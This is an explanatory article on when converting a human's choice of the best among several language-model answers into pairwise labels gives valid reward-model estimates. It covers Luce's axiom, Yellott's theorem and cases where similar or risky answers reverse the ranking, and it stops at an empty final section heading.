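# Turning One Choice Among Several Answers into Pairwise Comparisons: When the Conversion Is Statistically Valid

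## What does it mean to turn one choice among k answers into k-1 comparisons?

Developers train language models partly on human preferences. People read several answers to the same prompt and mark the one they like best, and a learning algorithm uses these choices to estimate how good each answer is. Much of the software for this step accepts only pairs of a better and a worse answer, so developers often convert each choice into several pairs by matching the picked answer, as the winner, with each of the others. Splitting a choice or a ranking into pairs and treating the pairs as independent is called *rank breaking*. Whether it gives correct estimates depends on how people choose and how the analyst counts the pairs.

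Suppose a person sees four answers, A, B, C and D, and picks A. The four answers form the *choice set*, and picking the best of them is a *k-way choice*, here with k = 4. The conversion produces three labels: A over B, A over C and A over D. In general, it produces k-1 *converted labels*, one for each answer the person didn't pick. A converted label looks the same as the record of a *direct comparison*, in which someone judges two answers shown on their own. If a file mixes the two kinds, nobody can tell them apart unless the file also stores which labels came from the same choice set.

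The three labels do not determine the order of B, C and D. B may have been nearly as good as A and D gibberish, or the other way round. Six rankings put A first, and all six produce the same three labels. The labels also do not record how close the choice was. Someone who wavered between A and B for a minute produces the same labels as someone who saw at a glance that A was best. The conversion did not lose this information, because the original pick did not contain it.

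A full ranking gives more pairs than a single pick. If the person ranks all four answers in the order A, B, C, D, six pairs follow, namely the three above plus B over C, B over D and C over D. A ranking of k answers gives k(k-1)/2 pairs, and a pick supplies a fraction 2/k of them. That is half when k = 4, but only 8 out of 36 when k = 9.

### Reward models and the three models of choice

Developers mainly use such labels to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a typical design. The developers removed the final layer of a language model and trained it to take in a prompt and a response and output a single number. They then trained a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

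Nobody supplies the correct scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to make stable, fine-grained distinctions when asked for an absolute number, so the researchers asked them for choices instead. Developers therefore need a formula that connects the unobservable scores to the choices people make.

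Three related formulas do this. Each starts by exponentiating an answer's score to get a positive weight w. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1 (scores of about 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0).

The *Bradley-Terry model* covers direct comparisons. An answer wins with a probability equal to its share of the two weights:

P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B) = 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67

Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves this probability unchanged, so only differences between scores matter.

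The *Luce model* extends the rule to a choice set of any size:

P(A picked from A, B, C, D) = w_A / (w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D) = 4 / 8 = 0.50

In machine learning this expression goes by the name of the softmax of the scores.

The *Plackett-Luce model* covers rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of Luce choices, in which the person picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

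P(A, then B, then C, then D) = 4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 0.125

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, present all three and note that the ranking formula reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are two answers. In the example, the odds between A and B are 2 to 1 in both the direct comparison and the four-way choice (0.50 against 0.25). This property, that the odds stay the same when other answers are added, is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

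### From best-of-four choices to pairs and rankings

The early work on language models did not convert choices into pairwise comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four options and recorded which one they picked. They used four because reading and understanding the prompt takes effort, and more options spread that effort over more answers. They fitted the reward model with a softmax loss, which applies the Luce model directly to the pick. About 5,000 such choices were enough to steer a model towards a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and they used 60,000 for summarisation.

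A year later, a team with several of the same members changed the format. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people two summaries of a Reddit post at a time and fitted the Bradley-Terry model. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of σ(score of the preferred summary − score of the other), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Annotators also marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better, which a bare pick does not record. The team found that labels given with lower confidence improved the reward model's accuracy less, but that keeping them was still better than dropping them.

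The published agreement rates do not show that picking from four answers is harder or gives noisier data than picking from two. The researchers in the 2019 project agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%. Those in the 2020 project agreed on 73% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect agreement, these rates come to 0.47 and 0.46. The two projects compared different texts, so the similarity may be partly luck.

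InstructGPT later used rankings. Lambert recounts that people ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and that the developers split each ranking into all its possible pairs.

The meaning of "comparison" kept shifting through these changes. The 5,000 comparisons of 2019 are four-way choices, which would convert into 15,000 pairs, while the 64,832 comparisons in the 2020 dataset are already pairs. Comparing the sizes of two preference datasets therefore requires knowing which unit each one uses.

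### Why developers convert

Pairs have since become the default, which is the most ordinary reason for converting. The sample training code in Lambert's textbook takes one batch of chosen answers and one batch of rejected answers, scores both, and applies the logistic loss to the difference. It does not accept a third answer. A developer with a set of four-way choices can either write a softmax loss and a data loader that keeps the four answers together, or convert the choices to pairs and use the existing pairwise code.

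The same step lets methods that rate or rank items from head-to-head results use choices among k items. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study how to find the best of many items when each query shows k of them and returns one winner. Their algorithm treats each result as k-1 pairwise wins, one over each other item shown, and keeps a running count of how often item i has beaten item j. It estimates the strength of i against j as i's wins over j divided by the total wins between the two, and it discards any item that does too badly against a strong reference item. These counts are simple to update and can combine results from different choice sets.

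The conversion is also attractive because one choice among four answers adds three comparisons to the dataset, although the person reads the prompt and decides only once. Ziegler and colleagues had already argued that showing four options was efficient, but they counted each choice once.

### How datasets of picks become pairs

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a large public dataset of four-way choices. The team at Meta hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each annotator held short conversations with a model and chose a preferred response from four at every turn. For the opening turn, a model wrote three of the responses together, under instructions meant to make them express different values, and the fourth was a default response from Meta's Llama model.

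The dataset's 233,319 "comparisons" appear to be picks, not pairs. The median annotator has 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, or roughly 2.6 per conversation, which fits one pick per turn in conversations of two to four turns. If the team had counted pairs, that figure would be about three times as high. Converting every pick into pairs would give 699,957 labels.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) converted part of this dataset to study whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. An automated grader rated the agreeability of each answer from 0 to 6, and the researchers compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones. Two of their three datasets, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, already consist of pairwise comparisons. To match that format, they expanded 10,964 four-way choices from Community Alignment into 32,891 pairs,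 one short of three pairs per choice. In the English-language subset, 3,144 choices became 9,432 pairs, exactly three per choice.

In the converted pairs, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 15.8% of cases, less agreeable in 14.3% and equally agreeable in the rest, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. These figures describe how the chosen answer compares, on average, with one drawn at random from those the person rejected, so they require no model of choice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also kept a measure based on the original four-answer format, and found that the chosen answer was the single most agreeable of the four in only 5.3% of choices. This result is hard to interpret because nearly 70% of the pairs are ties, so many choice sets may have had no single most agreeable answer.

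PRISM, an older dataset with 1,500 annotators, has been used differently. In the first turn of a PRISM conversation, the candidate responses come from a pool of 21 language models, and the model whose response the person prefers supplies the candidates for later turns. Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's prompts, but not its human choices, for training experiments. Some of these experiments used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on chosen-rejected pairs without a separate reward model. An automated judge built on GPT-4o compared two responses at a time and selected the one closer to a given value, such as traditional or secular attitudes. Because the resulting pairs record the judge's selections, the training results don't show whether pairs made from the annotators' own choices would have worked.

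### Three separate questions about validity

To ask whether the conversion is valid is to ask at least three things, and the answers can differ.

Someone who picks A as the best of four answers has put A above B, C and D on that occasion, so each label is true almost by definition as a report of the choice, unless the person did not read all four. The label is less reliable as a forecast of what the same person would choose if shown only A and B. With the weights used above, a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model would prefer A to B on a new occasion only two-thirds of the time.

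Even if every label is true, the labels together may not give the right scores. The converted pairs are a selected sample, because a choice produces a label between B and C only when one of them is chosen over every other answer shown. Whether this selection distorts the scores depends on how the other answers shown affect people's choices. Statisticians would ask whether the procedure is a *consistent estimator*, meaning one that approaches the true value as the data grow.

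The k-1 labels from one choice are not independent observations. With the same weights, A wins three independent comparisons, one against each rival, with probability 2/3 × 4/5 × 4/5 = 0.43, but one person picks A from the set of four with probability 0.50. Both events produce the same three labels, so a program that multiplies the pairwise probabilities (as the pairwise loss does, by adding their logarithms) computes 0.43 in either case.

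Even a simple average can depend on whether you count pairs or human choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count every pair once and report a pooled agreeability gap of 5.5 points over their three datasets. Community Alignment supplies 26% of the human choices in that pool but 52% of the pairs after conversion. Counting each human choice once instead would give a gap of about 7.6 points.

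## Under what assumption does the conversion give the right scores?

The conversion gives the right scores when people choose according to the Luce model. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived that model in 1959 from a single assumption about behaviour, now known as Luce's choice axiom.

### Luce's axiom

Write P_S(i) for the probability that a person picks answer i from the choice set S. Under the axiom, taking some answers away from S leaves the chances of the others in the same proportions. For any smaller set R made up of answers from S:

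P_R(i) = P_S(i) / (the sum of P_S(j) over all j in R)

Suppose a person picks A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If only A and D remain, the axiom gives A a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

IIA is the same assumption stated in terms of odds. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels the sum, so the odds between the two answers are the same in R as in S. In the example, they are 4 to 1 in both. Equal odds also imply the formula, because the odds between all the answers in a set determine their probabilities, which must add up to 1.

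In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) restates Luce's result that, when no choice is ever certain or impossible, a person's choices satisfy the axiom if and only if they fit the Luce model for some set of positive weights. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so 4, 3, 2 and 1 describe the person above just as well as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

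### Why the pairwise scores come out right

Take two answers, i and j, in a choice set whose weights add up to W. The choice produces a label between them only if the person picks one of the two. The person picks i with probability w_i / W and j with probability w_j / W. Given that one of them won, the probability that it was i is therefore:

(w_i / W) / (w_i / W + w_j / W) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

W cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry probability that i beats j in a direct comparison. The other answers shown affect how often a label between i and j appears, but not the probability that the label prefers i over j.

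We still need to check that an algorithm fitting scores to these labels will find the true scores. Minimising the total pairwise loss is the same as maximising the pairwise log-likelihood, which is the negative of that loss. At the maximum, the log-likelihood's slope with respect to every score is zero, so we need to check whether the expected slope is zero at the true scores.

Consider the slope with respect to the score of i, and only the part that comes from labels between i and j. If the person picks i, raising i's score increases the log-likelihood at a rate equal to the probability the model gave to j, which at the true scores is w_j / (w_i + w_j). If the person picks j, raising i's score reduces the log-likelihood at the rate w_i / (w_i + w_j). If the person picks something else, no label between the two exists and the slope is zero. The average over all these outcomes is:

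(w_i / W) × w_j / (w_i + w_j) − (w_j / W) × w_i / (w_i + w_j) = 0

The same cancellation happens for every pair, so the total is also zero. The pairwise log-likelihood is concave (it has no separate local peaks), so a point with zero slope is a maximum. That maximum is unique, up to adding the same constant to every score, as long as shared choice sets link all the answers directly or through a chain. For a fixed collection of answers, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value as people make more choices, and the fitted scores approach the true ones, which makes the pairwise fit a consistent estimator.

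Because the cancellation happens separately for each pair, the choice sets can differ in size and in the answers they contain. A file can combine labels from pairs, triples and sets of nine.

With weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, 1,000 choices from all four answers give about 400 wins for A, 300 for B, 200 for C and 100 for D. The conversion turns them into 3,000 labels:

| Pair | Choices that produce a label | Labels each way | Odds in direct comparisons |
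|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 700 | 400 to 300 | 4 to 3 |
| A and C | 600 | 400 to 200 | 2 to 1 |
| A and D | 500 | 400 to 100 | 4 to 1 |
| B and C | 500 | 300 to 200 | 3 to 2 |
| B and D | 400 | 300 to 100 | 3 to 1 |
| C and D | 300 | 200 to 100 | 2 to 1 |

Every pair has the right odds, but the labels are spread unevenly. The pair A and B has more than twice as many labels as the pair C and D, because people pick the strong answers more often.

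This unevenness slightly distorts any statistic that ignores which answer was the opponent. A wins 1,200 of its 1,800 labels, or 66.7%, while its average probability of winning a direct comparison against B, C and D is 67.9%. The win rate is lower because A is compared with B, its strongest opponent, more often than with D. The proof covers the odds within each pair and the scores that an algorithm fits to them, but not an overall win rate.

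### The pairs in which both answers lost

The labels can all be true and still be misleading, because some comparisons are missing. Suppose that a person has a definite value for every answer when choosing, and picks the answer with the highest value. In the table, 700 of the 1,000 choices produce no label between C and D. Each time, the person valued one of the two above the other but picked another answer that they valued more than both, so the comparison between C and D was not recorded. If the missing comparisons differ from the recorded ones, the labels are a biased sample of the person's true preferences.

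In an extreme case, the conversion can put two answers in the wrong order even though every label is true. Suppose A is always worth 7 to someone and C is always worth 5, while D is worth 9 on 30% of occasions and 1 on the rest. In direct comparisons, C beats D 70% of the time. When all three are offered together, the person picks A 70% of the time, D 30% of the time, and never C. Every label between C and D therefore favours D, because C is better than D only on occasions when A beats them both.

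Under Luce choice, recording only some of the comparisons does not bias the scores. With the earlier weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, C beats D two-thirds of the time in direct comparisons. If the person's values vary in the same way whether two answers are shown or four, the person values C above D on about 667 of the 1,000 occasions and D above C on about 333. The labels include 200 of the first group and 100 of the second. That leaves about 467 unrecorded comparisons in C's favour and 233 in D's, which is also 2 to 1. Recovering the missing comparisons would add data but leave the estimate the same.

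### Scores plus noise

A model of where the changing values come from makes it easier to see why the missing comparisons match the recorded ones. In the model Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, each answer has a fixed score, the person's momentary value for it is that score plus random noise, and the person picks the answer with the highest value. Models of this type are now called *random utility models*. Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise, but other distributions are possible, and each gives a different model of choice.

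The Luce model corresponds to noise with a *Gumbel distribution*, which Yellott calls the double exponential. Its density is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that the noise is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). Eric Holman and Anthony Marley proved that independent Gumbel noise produces Luce choices from sets of any size.

Their proof can be restated in terms of timers. Each answer has a timer that rings after a random, exponentially distributed time, at a rate equal to the answer's weight, so the timers of heavier answers tend to ring sooner. Minus the logarithm of a timer's ringing time equals the answer's score plus Gumbel noise, so the answer with the highest noisy score is the one whose timer rings first. Timer i rings first with probability w_i divided by the sum of the weights, by a standard property of exponential times.

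The timers also explain the missing pairs. The choice produces a label between C and D if the earlier of their two timers rings before A's and B's. For C and D, this depends only on the time of that earlier ring, which for exponential timers is independent of which of the two rang. So whether the pair gets a label is independent of which item the label favors.

### Yellott's theorem

The natural next step is to ask whether any other noise would work as well. Yellott answered this for models that meet the following conditions:

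- The noise terms of different answers are independent.
- They all have the same distribution, so answers differ only in their scores.
- The difference between two noise terms has a continuous distribution function that rises strictly over the whole number line. A higher score then always means a higher chance of winning, and no answer is ever certain to win or lose.

Under these conditions, a model reproduces the Luce model's choice probabilities for three answers, both among all three and within each pair, only if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. Shifting or rescaling that distribution does not change this result.

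The result depends on the independence condition. A person in a generous mood might value every answer more highly than usual, which would correlate the noise terms without changing any choice. Adding shared noise of this kind to a Gumbel model can produce any number of models with non-Gumbel noise that still produce Luce choices. Observing Luce choices therefore would not prove that people's judgements contain Gumbel noise.

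Yellott also conjectured that choices among three answers would identify any noise distribution. In a later note, Yellott gave a counterexample, in which two different kinds of noise produce identical choices for three objects. The result for Gumbel noise still stands, because its proof relies on the fact that the Gumbel distribution's characteristic function is never zero.

The best of k draws from a Gumbel distribution has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by log k. To show why this matters, Yellott imagines a person choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then between k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the overall chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times. In a random utility model, the person making the second choice compares the best of k draws for each drink. With Gumbel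 noise, this raises all three drinks by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. Yellott proved that, among models meeting the conditions above, only those with Gumbel noise pass this test for every k and every set of scores. On its own, the test is weaker than Luce's axiom, but within this class of models it implies the axiom.

The example also shows that independence is a strong assumption. Under it, a person forms a separate, unrelated value for each of several indistinguishable cups of coffee, which few people would do.

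### Why direct comparisons cannot confirm the assumption

Checking whether the Bradley-Terry model fits direct comparisons can provide evidence against the Luce model, but it can't justify the conversion, because a good fit proves nothing about choices from larger sets. One such check uses the fact that odds multiply in the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, then A should beat C with odds of 6 to 1.

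Direct comparisons depend only on the difference between two noise terms. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick showed in 1957 that a random utility model of this kind agrees with Bradley-Terry exactly when that difference has a logistic distribution. The difference is logistic for Gumbel noise and also for its mirror image, which has its long tail on the low side, so the two give identical predictions for every direct comparison.

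Ordinary and flipped Gumbel noise give different results when there are three or more answers. Suppose A, C and D have weights 4, 2 and 1. Under either kind of noise, A beats D with odds of 4 to 1 in direct comparisons. When all three are shown together, ordinary Gumbel noise gives them probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%, and the odds between A and D stay at 4 to 1. Flipped Gumbel noise gives 61%, 29% and 10%, with odds of 5.8 to 1. A developer who converted choices made under flipped noise would overstate A's lead over D, and could not detect the problem from direct comparisons, however many they collected.

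Besides flipped Gumbel noise, Yellott describes another alternative, which R. G. Laha built in 1964, but its formula takes up at least a page and nobody would seriously propose it as a theory of choice. Thurstone's normal noise is a more realistic alternative. Enough direct comparisons could in principle distinguish it from Gumbel noise, but Luce's 1959 table shows that the two make almost the same predictions for pairs. Testing the assumption requires choices from sets of at least three answers, ideally alongside direct comparisons of the same answers.

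### How fast the estimate settles down

The proof above concerns what happens as the number of choices grows without limit. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, proved a lemma for finite data. Fix two answers, i and j, and suppose that people make a series of choices from sets that all contain both. Let n_ij be the number of choices that either of them wins, and n_i the number that i wins. If people follow the Luce model, then for any margin η between 0 and 1 and any whole number v:

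P(n_i / n_ij exceeds w_i / (w_i + w_j) by at least η, and n_ij ≥ v) ≤ exp(−2vη²)

The same bound applies to errors in the other direction. With 500 labels between i and j, the chance of overestimating i's win probability by at least five percentage points is at most 8%, and with 1,000 labels it is at most 0.7%. These label counts are for a single pair. In the example with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, reaching 500 labels takes about 1,000 choices for A and D but nearly 1,700 for C and D.

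The proof replaces the person with a simulation. Before the first choice, someone tosses a biased coin many times and writes down the results. Each toss gives i with probability w_i / (w_i + w_j) and j otherwise. For each choice set, the simulation first decides whether i or j wins at all, with probability (w_i + w_j) / W. If not, it draws a winner from the other answers. If so, it takes the next result on the list. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018), which sketches the same proof, traces its success to IIA. The odds between i and j are the same in every choice set, so one list can serve them all. The labels between i and j are then just independent coin tosses, and a standard bound on coin tosses finishes the proof. (Labels for different pairs are another matter, because one choice can produce several of them at once.)

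The lemma allows the choice sets to vary over time, but each new set may depend only on the earlier sets, not on which answers won. This excludes a natural way of collecting data, in which the developer shows answers more often if they have done well so far. The expected slope for the next choice is still zero at the true scores, whatever the earlier results, so reacting to winners does not by itself move the fit away from those scores. But the number of labels for a pair then depends on how earlier labels turned out, so the simple bound may not hold.

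There are at least two ways round this. The best-item algorithm of Saha and Gopalan works in phases. It shows each group of items for a number of rounds set before those rounds begin, and only then discards the weak ones. Saha and Gaillard (2024), in *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves*, let their algorithm use past winners to pick every new set, and prove a bound that holds at all times at once. Over T choices, with probability at least 1 − 3Te^(−x), the observed share p of labels that i wins against j is never further from the truth than:

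√(2p(1 − p)x / n_ij) + 3x / n_ij

This protection makes the error bound looser. With 1,000 choices, 500 labels for the pair, an observed share of 0.8 and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.15, compared with 0.06 from the lemma for sets that ignore the winners. Both figures are worst-case bounds, and typical errors should be smaller.

### Proofs for rankings and for many answers

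The first consistency results for rank breaking are a few years older and concern full rankings. In 2013, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, asked which pairs an analyst can extract from a ranking and still recover the weights of the Plackett-Luce model. For their estimator, the condition is that when the analyst's rule records a pair i and j, the odds that i ranks above j equal the ratio of their weights, w_i to w_j. Pairing the top answer with each of the others meets this condition and produces exactly the labels that come from a single pick. Using all the pairs in a ranking also meets it, but keeping only pairs of neighbours does not unless all the weights are equal.

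Their estimator solves for weights that balance two quantities for each answer, without using the pairwise likelihood. For the first quantity, each rival's weight is multiplied by the share of rankings that record a win for the answer over that rival, and the products are summed. This sum should equal the second quantity, which is the answer's own weight times its recorded losses per ranking. For A in the running example, the first quantity is 0.4 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 2.4 and the second is 4 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 2.4. The validity of the conversion therefore does not depend on the logistic loss used in reward-model code.

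Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study the pairwise likelihood when the number of answers grows with the data. They split full rankings into all their pairs, treat the pairs as independent, and show that the largest error in any score still shrinks to zero. They add that a similar analysis applies to pairs taken only from the top of a ranking. Their result requires scores within a fixed range, choice sets of limited size and enough overlap between the sets. When n answers are equally likely to appear, each must appear in somewhat more than (log n)³ choice sets, up to a constant factor. An answer that one person sees once, next to three others that never appear again, is far from meeting this requirement.

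## What goes wrong when the odds depend on what else is on offer?

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom came in 1960 from the economist Gérard Debreu, who pointed out that similar options take choices mainly from each other. Textbooks usually illustrate this with a red bus and a blue bus. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) uses a red bus, a yellow bus and a train. A traveller offered any two of the three picks each half the time, but picks the train more often than either bus when all three are available. This is reasonable for someone who cares about buses and trains but not about colours. No Luce weights can produce these choices, because even odds in every pair require three equal weights, which would give each option a third of the choices when all three are available.

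In another example from Gul and colleagues, a traveller chooses among three buses of different colours and a train. In a direct comparison, the traveller picks any one of the buses over the train 60% of the time. With all four on offer, the traveller still takes a bus 60% of the time, but those choices are split evenly among the three buses, so each bus gets 20% and the train gets 40%. If we convert 100 such choices into pairwise labels, 20 labels favour any given bus over the train and 40 favour the train over that bus. The converted labels therefore rank the train above each bus, even though the traveller usually picks the bus when only those two are on offer.

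*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) explains why people might choose like this. Suppose people split evenly between a bicycle and a pony, mostly because some like machines and others like animals. If we add a second bicycle that differs only in colour and trim, the people who chose the pony still choose it, and the rest divide between the bicycles. The pony keeps half of the choices and each bicycle gets a quarter. In a random utility model, the values of the two bicycles rise and fall together from one person to the next, so their noise terms are correlated. This breaks the independence condition in Yellott's theorem.

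### Two similar answers against a third

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, applied the objection to language models. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses reward models.) In their example, 60% of people like two answers equally and see nothing in a third, while the other 40% like only the third. Call the similar answers A and A2 and the other one B. People who like both A and A2 pick between them at random, so 100 choices split 30, 30, 40:

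| People | Pick from A, A2 and B | Label between A and B | Pick if shown only A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | A over B | A |
| 30 | A2 | none | A |
| 40 | B | B over A | B |

The converted labels favour B by 40 to 30, while direct comparisons would favour A by 60 to 40. The whole difference comes from the 30 people who picked A2. They prefer A to B, but their choices produce no label comparing the two. Under Luce choice, the missing comparisons would split in the same ratio as the recorded ones, but here all 30 favour A.

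Fitting scores to the converted labels puts B above A by log(4/3), or 0.29, whereas fitting them to direct comparisons would put A above B by log(3/2), or 0.41. Collecting more choices makes the first estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

The number of similar answers needed to reverse the order depends on the size of the majority. If a share p of people like m interchangeable answers and everyone else likes one other answer, each of the m gets p/m of the choices. The order reverses once m is greater than p/(1 − p). Reversing a 60% majority's preference takes two similar answers, 70% takes three, and 90% takes ten. The scores can be very inaccurate even when the order is correct. With a 90% majority and two similar answers, the odds of each against the other answer are 4.5 to 1 in the labels but would be 9 to 1 in direct comparisons.

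### When everyone follows the Luce model but the group does not

The people in the last example have fixed tastes and break ties at random, but the problem may also arise with noisier choosers. The proof in the previous section assumed that every choice came from the same set of weights. Pooling people with different weights can make the conversion invalid even if each of them follows the Luce model exactly.

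Suppose that 60% of people have weights 9, 9 and 1 for A, A2 and B, and the other 40% have weights 1, 1 and 9. In direct comparisons, A beats B with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. When people see all three answers, their choices give:

P(A) = 0.6 × 9/19 + 0.4 × 1/11 = 0.32

P(B) = 0.6 × 1/19 + 0.4 × 9/11 = 0.36

B ranks first in the pooled labels. Within each group the labels have the right odds, so a developer who knew which group each person belonged to could convert each group's choices separately. Mixtures of this kind satisfy IIA only if everyone's weights are in the same proportions, although Xu and colleagues list them among the models that satisfy it.

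*MoPLEx* (2026) fits a Plackett-Luce model for each subgroup, all at once, when nobody knows who belongs to which subgroup. It uses several models because a single ranking model cannot capture subgroups that rank answers differently. The method uses rankings rather than single picks. In the paper's synthetic experiments, a mixture of Bradley-Terry models did no better than guessing when there were more than two subgroups.

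### A reversal without similar answers

Removing near-duplicates from every choice set would not fully solve the problem. The figures in the next example, which is not from the literature, follow from the stated probabilities alone.

A steady answer, such as a plain explanation, is always worth 0 to the person choosing. Each risky answer, such as a joke that might not amuse them, is worth +1 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The person picks the answer with the highest value and breaks ties at random.

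The steady answer wins 60% of direct comparisons with any risky one and has a higher average value (0 versus −0.2). But against three risky answers, it wins only if all three fail, which happens with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The risky answers share the remaining 78.4%, or about 26.1% each. The converted labels therefore rank every risky answer above the steady one.

| Risky answers on offer | Steady answer picked | Each risky answer picked | Steady answer's share of its labels against one risky answer |
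|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 60% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 32.0% | 53% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 26.1% | 45% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 12.3% | 12% |

The missing labels again explain the reversal. With three risky answers on offer, about 523 of every 1,000 choices produce no label between the steady answer and a particular risky one, because the person picked one of the other two risky answers. In 384 of those cases the person valued the steady answer more than that risky one, and in only 139 did they value the risky one more.

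The noise terms in this example are independent, so the cause differs from that of the bus problem. The risky answers vary in value and the steady answer does not, which breaks Yellott's condition that all noise terms have the same distribution. The steady answer is chosen only if its value is higher than that of every risky answer, and a larger choice set gives more risky answers a chance to exceed it. A developer could see this pattern with any mix of steady and risky answers, even if no two of them were alike.

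### The condition for a majority to lose

Xu and colleagues also proved a general result for two types of people and two types of answer. Each person likes one of the two types of answer and is indifferent among answers of that type. Let p be the share of people who like the more popular type, and ζ the probability that the original language model writes an answer of that type. The language model writes each of the k answers in a choice set independently. The reward model has one score for each type, and the developer fits it with the softmax loss.

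Their Proposition 4 uses this quantity:

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k)

F is the average share of popular-type answers in choice sets that contain both types. Sets with only one type are excluded because a choice from them gives no evidence about which type people prefer. If k is at least 3 and p is less than F(ζ), the reward model scores the less popular type higher, and the probability that the trained language model writes an answer of the popular type approaches zero as the number of choices grows.

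The popular answers lose if their share of the answers in mixed choice sets (F) is larger than their supporters' share of the population. This cannot happen with two answers, because a mixed pair contains one of each type, so F is 1/2. For a language model that writes the popular type 80% of the time, F is 0.60 with three answers, 0.66 with four and 0.77 with nine. A 65% majority would therefore win with three answers per choice set and lose with four. F stays below (k − 1)/k because a mixed set must contain at least one answer of the less popular type. With four answers, the type preferred by 75% or more of the population therefore always wins under these assumptions.

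The same pattern appeared in simulations where 60% of people preferred the popular type of answer and the original model wrote that type 80% of the time. Given enough data, training on pairs led the language model to write the popular type consistently, while training on larger choice sets led it to write the other type. The original model's tendency to write the popular type caused the problem, because the more often it did so, the more those answers competed with one another.

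The claim that the popular type disappears altogether depends on the training objective, which rewards high-scoring answers and penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the paper's formula, the reward grows with the number of choices and the penalty does not, so with enough choices even a small gap in scores outweighs the penalty. If a developer kept the two in a fixed ratio, training would still push the model in the wrong direction, but only part of the way.

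The proposition is about the softmax loss, but counting labels gives the same condition for converted pairs. In a mixed choice set where a fraction f of the k answers are of the popular type, a person who likes that type produces k(1 − f) labels that rank it above the other type. A person with the opposite taste produces kf labels with the opposite ranking. Averaged over mixed sets, a choice produces pk(1 − F) labels for the popular type and (1 − p)kF against it. The labels against it outnumber those for it exactly when p is less than F.

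### The Oppenheimer experiment

To test whether a real reward model would make this mistake, Xu and colleagues trained one on answers to a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" The correct answer is no. They collected 200 answers each from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and set aside half for testing. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer, while GPT-4 tended to add information about Oppenheimer.

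GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For each choice, the researchers instructed it to answer as someone who wanted either a concise answer (with probability 0.3) or to learn more about the question (with probability 0.7). It typically picked a GPT-3.5 answer under the first instruction and a GPT-4 answer under the second. The simulated annotators therefore picked GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, however many answers they saw.

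The team built two training sets of 800 queries each. Every query had one answer from GPT-3.5, along with one answer from GPT-4 in the first set and three in the second. The reward model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a final layer that output a score, and the team trained it with the softmax loss for 150 steps. They tested the reward models on 1,000 new pairs, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and averaged the results over three runs.

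After training on pairs, the reward model predicted the simulated annotator's choice about 70% of the time. It almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher, and always doing so would have given roughly the same accuracy. After training on sets of four, it was right less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

The annotators' choices violate IIA by a wide margin. If GPT-4's answers win 70% of direct comparisons with GPT-3.5's, the Luce model predicts that a GPT-3.5 answer will win only 3/(3 + 7 + 7 + 7), or 12.5%, of choices against three GPT-4 answers. It won about 30%. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can fit that figure only by overrating GPT-3.5.

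### Why the softmax loss does not help

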